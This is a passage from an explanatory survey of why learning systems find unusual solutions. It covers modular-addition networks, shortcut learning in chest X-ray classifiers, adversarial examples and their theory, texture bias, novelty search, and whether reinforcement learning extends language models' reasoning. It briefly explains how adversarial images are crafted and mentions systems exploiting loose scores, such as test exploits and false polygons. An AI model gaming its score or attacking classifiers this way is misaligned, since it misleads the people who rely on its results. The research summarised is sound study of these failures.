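The trigonometric identities the network uses are in school textbooks, so people had neither abandoned this kind of solution nor been unable to reach it. They don't add with the identities because subtracting 113 is far less work for someone who knows how to count. The network had never learned to count, and the table it had to complete has the structure of a circle.

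A mathematician may not find the method strange, because putting numbers on a circle is a standard way to think about modular addition, and breaking a repeating pattern into waves is a standard way to analyse it. Zhong and colleagues call the clock "familiar", and Kantamneni and Tegmark write that the periods they found were surprising at first but sensible. This objection seems right about the circle but is less convincing about the details, since few mathematicians asked to build an adding machine would run five circles at once and choose the answer by a vote.

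The network's accuracy does not depend on the observer. It correctly answered nearly all of the roughly 8,900 sums it had never seen, because the identities it uses hold for every pair of numbers, whether or not the pair was in the training data. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that when we say a model understands something, we are claiming that its inner workings would justify our trust if we examined them. The small network comes close to meeting that standard, but only for a closed task. It has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, so its task includes no equivalent of a longer sum.

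The pizza networks use a less intuitive method than the clock, and they also got every sum right. Their method is weak on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on a circle, which Zhong and colleagues found by working through the geometry.

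## Image classifiers that rely on patterns people do not use

Unlike modular addition, classifying photographs is an open-ended task. A classifier can use any pattern that separates the classes in its training images, including one that nobody put there on purpose, and later images may lack that pattern.

### The tanks and the weather

In the best-known cautionary tale about such classifiers, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly on the training photographs and on others held back for testing, but no better than chance on a new set. Then someone notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures in one kind of weather and all the others in another, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

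The tank experiment probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which disagree on almost every detail. The tanks are in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others, and they may be American, Russian or made of plywood. The network picks up on the sky, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network. No version leads back to a report of the experiment. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus left out the word when he retold it in a book that year. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate search for the source, ruled out a promising data set because of the 1992 article.

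The tank story may have started with a comment at a conference. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk, about fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He said at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one seems to have confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a tank detector for the Army in the early 1960s, which may be the one Fredkin heard about. Kanal wrote that it performed well enough for the Army to classify the results, which prevented him from publishing them.

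*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tale exaggerates a real problem. Researchers now routinely vary the brightness of training images, and large collections come from many photographers. Classifiers usually do worse on a new collection but don't fail completely. In a 2011 test, an older type of classifier's score at recognising cars fell from 57% to 36%.

### X-rays from three hospital systems

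Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented a case similar to the tank story. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

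The AUC measures a classifier's accuracy as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The high score depended partly on detecting which site an image came from. Mount Sinai supplied more than nine in ten of the pneumonia images from the two sites, and NIH supplied four in five of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would score 0.861. This ranking doesn't help within a single hospital system, where the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its score in Indiana was about as high as the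 better of these two, so its ability to tell patients in the same hospital apart had not collapsed.

A network trained to identify which hospital system an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But most parts of the image were enough on their own, perhaps because of differences in processing or compression. Another network could tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards without error. Zech and colleagues looked through the images and found that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

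To test whether the networks used such clues, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each site. In every sample, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the sites varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
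| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on data from the hospitals they were trained on, but they did no better on the Indiana data. It is less certain whether this clue made them worse there, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Researchers use the term *shortcut learning* when a network learns a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its data, instead of what people wanted it to recognise. Unlike memorised answers, a shortcut also works on new images from the same source, so an ordinary test on held-back images can't expose it.

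### Changes too small to see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. With images, the alteration is often too small for people to notice. The attacker usually applies gradient descent to the picture instead of the weights. If L(x, t) is the network's error when the desired answer for picture x is t, the attacker looks for

the picture x′ that minimises L(x′, t), with x′ no further than ε from x,

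where t is the wrong answer and ε is a small limit on the total change.

Small changes to a picture can have a large effect on a classifier because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each of which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of these numbers, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 0.02.

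The cyclic attack on KataGo is a similar attack in Go, except that the adversary has to play legal moves. Image attacks also transfer from one network to another. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), a standard attack produced the chosen wrong answer 99.6% of the time in the network it targeted and 52.1% of the time in a separately trained one. This would be surprising if adversarial examples exploited only accidental faults of a single network.

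### Right answers from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many attacks work by altering patterns that do help classify images. They define a *feature* as any number calculated from an image. If y is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature f is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to every image.

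Suppose two features both equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A small change to the pixels can shift the first, robust feature by at most 0.1 and the second, fragile feature by at most 2. If someone alters a picture of a cat in this way to fool the classifier, the robust feature is still at least 0.9, but the fragile one can drop to −1, the value for a dog. Ordinary training gives the robust feature no advantage, because both features work equally well on unaltered pictures.

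Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use fragile features of this kind by building a training set in which almost no other features could help predict the labels.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training photograph they chose a target category, and altered the photograph very slightly until the network assigned it to that category.
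3. They labelled the altered photograph with the target category. To a person it might look like a picture of a bird with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. Under the fixed rule, for example, every bird was assigned the target "cat" and every deer the target "dog". They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

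| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images (restricted) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, and the new network did far better, although a person would have judged nearly all its training labels wrong. If the alterations had been noise that affected only the first network, the new one would have learned nothing useful for classifying ordinary photographs. It must have learned patterns that the alterations had added to the "cat" pictures and that unaltered pictures of cats also contain.

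The fixed rule gives the stronger evidence, despite the lower score. Under that rule, what people can see in a training picture perfectly predicts its label, but the label doesn't match what the picture shows. A network that relied on visible content would label ordinary birds as cats and get almost every test image wrong. The new network could have used either the easy visible patterns or the imperceptible ones, and it used the imperceptible ones often enough to classify 43.7% of the test images correctly.

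In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with considerable resistance, so the fragility comes partly from the data, not only from the way networks learn.

### Features and bugs

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six replies. Two respondents, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but successfully repeated the main experiment.

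Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested a more ordinary explanation, that the alterations might have added faint traces of robust features, such as a little of a cat's outline. A simple classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target pictures, so such traces explain part of that result. After training on the fixed-rule pictures, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the traces do not explain the result of that stronger experiment.

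Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples have no useful pattern behind them. He altered pictures to fool one network while ten others still recognised the original object. The altered pictures fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a new network only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly. It had learned the visible rule because there was nothing else to learn from the alterations.

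He also trained a fragile network on a task with no subtle patterns, telling black squares from white ones. The squares had slight random noise, and one in ten had the wrong label. The network was robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had trained long enough to fit even the wrong labels, a tiny alteration changed its answer on almost every test square, so overfitting to those labels caused the fragility.

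Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, the original team, accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that such "bugs" exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because some attacks exploit useful patterns. Nakkiran's results support the link between useful patterns and attacks that carry over between networks, since the attacks that taught a new network nothing were also the ones that did not carry over.

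In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) found that a network can learn to classify ordinary images from a training set of unaltered pictures in which every label is wrong. The labels were another network's mistakes. If that network had labeled a horse on grass a frog, for instance, the new one could learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. Wallace treats the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from errors. This changes the description of that experiment more than its conclusion, because copying the patterns another network uses helps on new images only if those patterns are predictive. But learning from labels that look wrong does not by itself show that a pattern is imperceptible, since a green background is easy to see. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the evidence for imperceptibility is the small size of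 the alterations to the images.

The debate about what causes adversarial examples has continued. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

### Texture against shape

Patterns that people do see can also carry a different weight in a network. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, while people go by shape. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images with conflicting cues, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. For each network they calculated

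shape bias = (answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture).

People scored high on the test, while the networks scored low. The result became a standard example of how machine vision differs from human vision, and the test became the usual way to measure that difference.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found faults in the test. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the image than shape did. It also carried over colours and bits of outline. People answered by clicking on icons showing the objects' silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

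In their own experiment, they removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into squares and shuffled the squares to destroy shape, smoothed the pictures to reduce texture, or took out the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the same 800 images into 16 categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
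|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network of the kind in the original debate. With basic training, its accuracy fell most when the shuffled squares were small, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relies more on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, than on texture. That comparison is shaky because, by their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing people and networks on the same pictures is safer. With smoothing, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. The network did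 depend more on fine surface detail than people do, even if "biased towards texture" overstates this.

Training made a large difference. A modern training method more than doubled the score of the same ResNet-50 design on the 36 shuffled squares, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came close to people in every column. The type of image also mattered. Networks trained on satellite photographs relied heavily on texture, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

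Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that people often can't identify the textures in the conflict images either. They also object that the formula gives the same shape bias to a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a new set of 6,000 images with clearer cues, on which ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, almost exactly even. But the new test shows shape and texture separately, so it measures how well a network recognises each rather than which one it favours when they conflict.

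*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to avoid the conflict between cues. The two pictures in each pair are made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it names both correctly, which it cannot do from the pieces alone. The best of 86 models approached human scores. Two models with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams. Training on repainted pictures, a common way to raise shape bias, hardly helped.

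The best vision models in these studies are therefore much closer to people than those of 2019. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks also come to rely on shape if their training imitates how human vision develops. This is further evidence that reliance on texture is not a fixed property of neural networks.

### Unseen, local and fragile patterns

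A pattern that people cannot see may still predict correctly wherever a classifier is used. The imperceptible patterns in CIFAR-10 are good candidates, but Ilyas and colleagues tested them on photographs from the same collection, so their experiment doesn't show how well the patterns would work on photographs from other sources.

The hospital markings predicted pneumonia only in that dataset. Testing a network at another hospital can reveal such a cue, but it won't reveal every misleading one. Zech and colleagues mention that chest tubes, which treat a collapsed lung, often appear in X-rays that show the condition. A network could learn to detect the tube, do well in every hospital, and still miss patients who have not been treated yet.

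Other patterns predict the correct label reliably until someone tampers with them. The fragile features in CIFAR-10 help the network classify ordinary photographs but mislead it on photographs altered to attack it. Testing on new photographs, however varied, may never reveal this weakness if nobody has altered them on purpose.

None of these patterns comes from a region that people had searched and abandoned. People had never perceived the patterns that classifiers use to recognise birds, perhaps because, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests, our eyes are not sharp enough or we cannot take in patterns spread across a whole image. This limit may not be absolute, since the same work describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels computers would give to most of the adversarial images they saw. The hospital markings are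 easy to see, but they were of little use for predicting pneumonia until Zech and colleagues combined images from places with very different rates of it.

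## How far wide exploration explains the cases

The wide-exploration explanation is that the system searched widely and that people had avoided or abandoned the region where the solution lay. In the table, a case fits fully if both claims hold, and partly if only one holds or both hold loosely.

| Case | What the search visited | What people had done in the region | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | At most 250,000 of 10⁵⁴² strings, mostly close relatives | Avoided it, because they could not calculate there | In part |
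| Evolved radio | 20 runs among some 10⁴⁵¹ switch settings | Knew it well, since radios are familiar | No |
| Spacecraft antenna | Thousands of shapes, perhaps millions | Avoided it, because they could not test enough shapes | In part |
| Falling towers and other test exploits | Often very little | Avoided it, because the solutions are useless | No |
| Robot walking on its elbows | A candidate for every type of gait | Dismissed it as impossible | Fully |
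| Spinning robots | Little, since such solutions fill much of the space | Overlooked it | No |
| AlphaEvolve's constructions | Up to millions of candidates for some problems | Overlooked it, or found it too slow to work through | In part |
| Move 37 | Few positions during the game, after millions of games of self-play | Mostly dismissed it | In part |
| Cyclic attack on KataGo | Games against one opponent, with 14% of that opponent's training compute | Overlooked it | No |
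| Unit distance disproof | Perhaps a few hundred ideas in the successful run | One expert gave up on it and most overlooked it | In part |
| Addition by trigonometry | One path of 40,000 steps | Knew the method but had no use for it | No |
| Image classifiers | One path per network | Did not perceive the patterns, or had no use for them | No |

Only the elbow walk fully fits the wide-exploration explanation, and it came from MAP-Elites, an unusual algorithm designed to explore. The cases are not a random sample of unusual solutions, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind is.

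Whether wide exploration explains a case also depends on what counts as wide. Thompson's search was wide compared with what engineers had tried in that region, but tiny compared with the whole search space. The explanation seems to require something in between, where the search samples many quite different candidates. Thompson's search did not meet that standard because the candidates in its population were closely related.

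### Why people stop looking

Experiments on chess players give some support to the human half of the explanation. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave 34 strong players a position with two winning solutions. One was a smothered mate in five moves, a sequence every good player knows. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit.

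Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All six grandmasters found the three-move win, but only three of the six international masters and two of the 11 masters did. None of the 11 candidate masters found it. The researchers then moved one black bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move win intact, and everyone who had missed that win found it.

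To measure the size of the effect, the researchers showed the second position to 24 weaker players. The international masters had done about as well on the first position as players rated some 600 points lower did on the second. The masters and candidate masters showed a similar drop. A gap of that size normally means the weaker player has almost no chance in a game. Twelve experts who were shown both solutions underestimated the effect, guessing that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

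The players who failed gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds. Those who succeeded took seven to ten, so longer searching does not explain their success. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) describes a further study by the same researchers, who tracked candidate masters' eyes. The players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes stayed mainly on the squares that matter for the smothered mate.

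So a good solution can keep competent people from noticing a better one within their reach. The players never entered the region they thought they were searching, so they did not quite abandon it. Erdős's grid may have had a similar effect on mathematicians. But the strongest players did find the better solution, and the wide-exploration explanation is usually about what the best people in a field have missed. Since only six grandmasters were tested, on one chess problem, their success may not mean much for problems that have occupied experts for decades.

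People also give up too early. In *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015), 24 students spent ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner, and produced 21.8 ideas on average. They predicted they would produce 9.8 more in another ten minutes, a drop of 55%, but they produced 15.0, a drop of 31%. Outside raters judged the later ideas slightly more original, scoring them 1.88 on a three-point scale against 1.76 for the earlier ones.

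The error seems to be larger when a task calls for creativity. In another of the studies, people spent four minutes on problems in which they had to find a word that links three others, such as "table" for "manners", "round" and "tennis". They expected to solve 6.3 more problems in a second four minutes and solved 8.7. A separate group did story-based arithmetic problems, expected to solve 5.4 and solved 5.1, a difference that could be chance. Lucas and Nordgren think that creative work feels hard even when it is going well, because most attempts fail and there is little sign of progress. They think people use that feeling to predict how well they will do.

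A genetic algorithm has no such feeling and runs until it reaches its set limit. This is an advantage, but the studies measured it only over minutes, and Kellogg Insight (2016) notes that it is unclear whether the results apply over hours, days or weeks. Tsimerman's decision to stop pursuing a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture was also a judgement about how to use the limited time in a career, and it may have been sensible given what he knew.

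Both sets of experiments concern solutions that people could have reached, so they help explain move 37, the unit distance disproof and some of AlphaEvolve's results, but not the tone circuit. People could not have designed that circuit on paper, however long they worked at it.

### Rewarding difference instead of progress

If evolutionary search explored widely by nature, rewarding exploration should make little difference. Joel Lehman, who later collected the anecdotes about digital evolution, tested something close to this with Kenneth Stanley in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary fitness function rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. *Novelty search* ignored the goal and rewarded a robot for finishing far from where other robots, including an archive of earlier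 ones, had finished. As a control, they ran a version that chose parents at random.

The harder of the two mazes was *deceptive*, which means the score led the search away from the solution. Some dead ends came close to the goal, and a robot on the right route first had to move away from the goal.

| Method | Runs that solved the easier maze | Runs that solved the deceptive maze |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for progress | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
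| Reward for difference | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random choice of parents | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the deceptive maze, rewarding progress was no better than choosing parents at random because it led the robots into dead ends. A map of where they finished shows them crowded there under the ordinary score, but spread through the whole maze under novelty search. Both searches used the same algorithm, settings and limit of 250,000 trials, so the difference came from the reward. Selecting for a score narrows a search, and premise 2 of the explanation therefore fails for ordinary evolution whenever the score is misleading.

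Exploration was very effective when it happened, which gives the explanation some support, but its success depended on the setting. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only five of 100 runs, compared with two of 100 for search using the ordinary score. Robots now had endless new places to finish that had nothing to do with solving the maze. Both the walls and the decision to compare robots by where they finished had been directing the search.

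Reinforcement learning can have the same trouble when rewards are misleading or rare. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes Go-Explore, a program built for video games in which points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. It stored each new situation it reached and the actions that led there, then returned to a stored situation and tried random actions from it. It beat the human world record in a game on which standard reinforcement learning had failed. Its designers, who included Lehman and Stanley, had to build in the exploration that the standard methods lacked.

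### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this helps a model find new solutions or only makes it more reliable at finding solutions the *base model* (the model before this training) could already produce.

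They usually test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on the first attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, since its chance on B is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%, while the trained model would still solve only A.

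Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions extended the range of problems it could solve.

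Liu and colleagues replied later in 2025 with ProRL, a method of training for much longer on more varied tasks. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reported lasting gains over the base model on some difficult tasks and plateaus on others. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then tested the ProRL models, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but no longer solved 175 that the base model did. On one hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's first version was right on the first attempt 96% of the time and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

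One reason why training rarely reaches new solutions is that it learns only from differences between attempts. In a common method, each attempt's reward r becomes

(r − average reward) / spread of the rewards,

with a tiny constant added to the spread so that it is never zero. If all the attempts at a problem fail, every r is 0, so is the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by giving the model a few worked solutions from a teacher, for 20 problems near the limit of its ability, before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The new ideas came at least partly from the teacher, so the gain is not clear evidence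 of exploration.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a better case for it. Chen and colleagues followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that a fair number became solvable during ordinary training. The total number of solvable problems still fell because the model lost more than it gained. Failing 256 times does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts would fail all 256 about 60% of the time. But Chen and colleagues also ran a version of training that used only problems with no success in eight attempts, and it raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. In this version, the model learned only from its failures, as training made its wrong answers less likely.

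More attempts during training also help. *BroRL* (2025) reports that a model trained with ProRL stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 attempts per problem barely improved it, but training with 512 improved it steadily, so standard training had apparently explored too little.

The two sides may partly be describing the same thing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves steps a model can already take, which makes long solutions feasible. If each step is right 80% of the time, a 50-step solution succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. A solution that would almost never have appeared now turns up regularly, even though none of its steps is new. There is also some evidence that training produces new mechanisms. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026)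 identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role early in training and a clear one by the end.

Results vary from one laboratory to another. In *What Broke &amp; Why*, a practitioners' account from November 2026, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The trained model solved 19, and none of the ten that the base model had failed. The team therefore cancelled a longer run and did not test ProRL's central idea. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. That seems the best reading of the evidence, although most of the evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and the largest models may behave differently.

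AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games to steer its exploration, but a language model starts with a strong bias toward the kinds of things people write. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly sharpens that bias. If this is also true of the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture, its success owed more to the text it had already learned from than to exploration during reinforcement learning.

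### Missing rules and loose scores

Funes thought that evolved designs look strange because nobody imposes human design rules on them. If so, even a narrow search should give strange results when the rules are absent, as happened with the tone circuit and Krenn's single graph. A wide search should also give familiar results when the rules are present, and rerunning Thompson's experiment with compulsory clocks and modules would be a good test of this. The antenna is mild evidence against Funes's explanation because it looked strange despite the team's restrictions, but those restrictions were not the rules that antenna designers usually follow when they choose a shape.

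Other strange solutions exist because the score did not match what people wanted. If a loose score is the cause, tightening it should remove the solution even if the search stays as wide. Tightening the score did remove Sims's falling towers and AlphaEvolve's false polygons, though Ofria needed several attempts with his organisms. Loose scoring is by far the best explanation of the test exploits. It cannot explain the unit distance disproof, because the task required a correct proof and the model produced one.

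### Why random searches favour simple outcomes

A method's inductive bias can produce a strange solution with almost no exploration. One source of bias is that some outcomes can be encoded in many more ways than others. Suppose a string of ten bits describes a row of eight black or white tiles. The first two bits choose a block length of 1, 2, 4 or 8. The next bits give the colours of the tiles in the block, which repeats until the row is full, and any leftover bits have no effect. There are 1,024 strings and 256 possible rows.

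| Type of row | Number of such rows | Strings that produce each row |
|---|---|---|
| All one colour | 2 | 209 |
| Alternating colours | 2 | 81 |
| Other patterns that repeat after four tiles | 12 | 17 |
| No repeated block | 240 | 1 |

An all-white row needs only one bit for its block. The other seven bits can take any value, which gives 128 strings, and longer all-white blocks add 81 more. A random string is therefore 209 times as likely to give an all-white row as any particular irregular row. The two plain rows account for 41% of all strings but less than 1% of the rows. A search that tried a few dozen strings would find both plain rows almost at once and miss nearly all the irregular ones.

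Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, argue that many systems behave like this. They give an upper limit on the probability that a random input produces an output x:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b).

Here K(x) estimates the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. Complicated outputs must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too. The researchers found the pattern in systems as different as RNA folding and sets of differential equations. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to living things in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, arguing that protein complexes and RNA shapes are often simple and symmetrical because random mutations produce such shapes more often, even if natural selection does not favour symmetry.

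Neural networks seem to have a similar bias. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. When the weights were chosen at random, some functions, mostly simple ones, came up again and again. If all the functions were equally likely, the same one would practically never appear twice.

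Two studies examined how much gradient descent itself contributes. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared how likely training is to find a given function with how likely random weights are to produce it, counting only weights that fit the training data. The two probabilities were closely related. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) guessed weights at random until a network fitted the training images in small image-classification tasks. The resulting networks did about as well on new images as trained ones. Guessing is impractical for large networks, so it is less certain that the result applies to them.

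A bias towards simplicity can explain strange solutions because what is simple for a network or a robot need not be simple for a person. Spinning was the easy solution for Watson and Ficici's robots, and addition by trigonometry was probably the easy one for the small network. Nobody has shown that the tone circuit was simple in this sense, so the bias is only a possible explanation there.

The inductive-bias explanation predicts that changing the encoding or the network will change the solution even if the search stays the same. Wide exploration gives no reason to expect this. Zhong and colleagues did something like this test when they varied the strength of attention in their networks, and the method of addition changed from the "clock" algorithm to the "pizza" algorithm.

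### Networks that end up alike

If a search is biased towards certain solutions, separate runs should also find similar ones, whereas a search that samples evenly from many good solutions should usually find different ones. The evidence so far favours bias. Adversarial images made to fool one classifier often fool another, variants of the cyclic attack beat several Go programs, and networks trained on modular addition repeatedly learn solutions that use sine and cosine waves.

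*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) suggests, much more broadly, that networks are converging on a shared picture of the world, partly because they prefer simple solutions. The researchers compared networks by checking whether they treat the same items as similar. For example, an image model may place photographs of a beach and a harbour near each other, and a language model may do the same with their captions. Agreement between image models and language models increased as the models became more capable. However, it reached only about 0.16 on a scale up to 1, and the researchers left open whether that is a lot. Models that learn from overlapping parts of the internet could also agree because of their data.

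Stanley and Lehman are among those who dispute that good performance implies good internal structure. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures, each generated by a small network, by choosing whichever they found most interesting. According to Quanta Magazine, Stanley once bred a sports car there from an alien's face, which he might never have managed had he been trying to make a car. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The trained networks produced nearly identical pictures, but their internal structure was different. Changing a single weight in an evolved network might open and close a mouth, whereas such changes in the trained networks tended to distort the whole picture.

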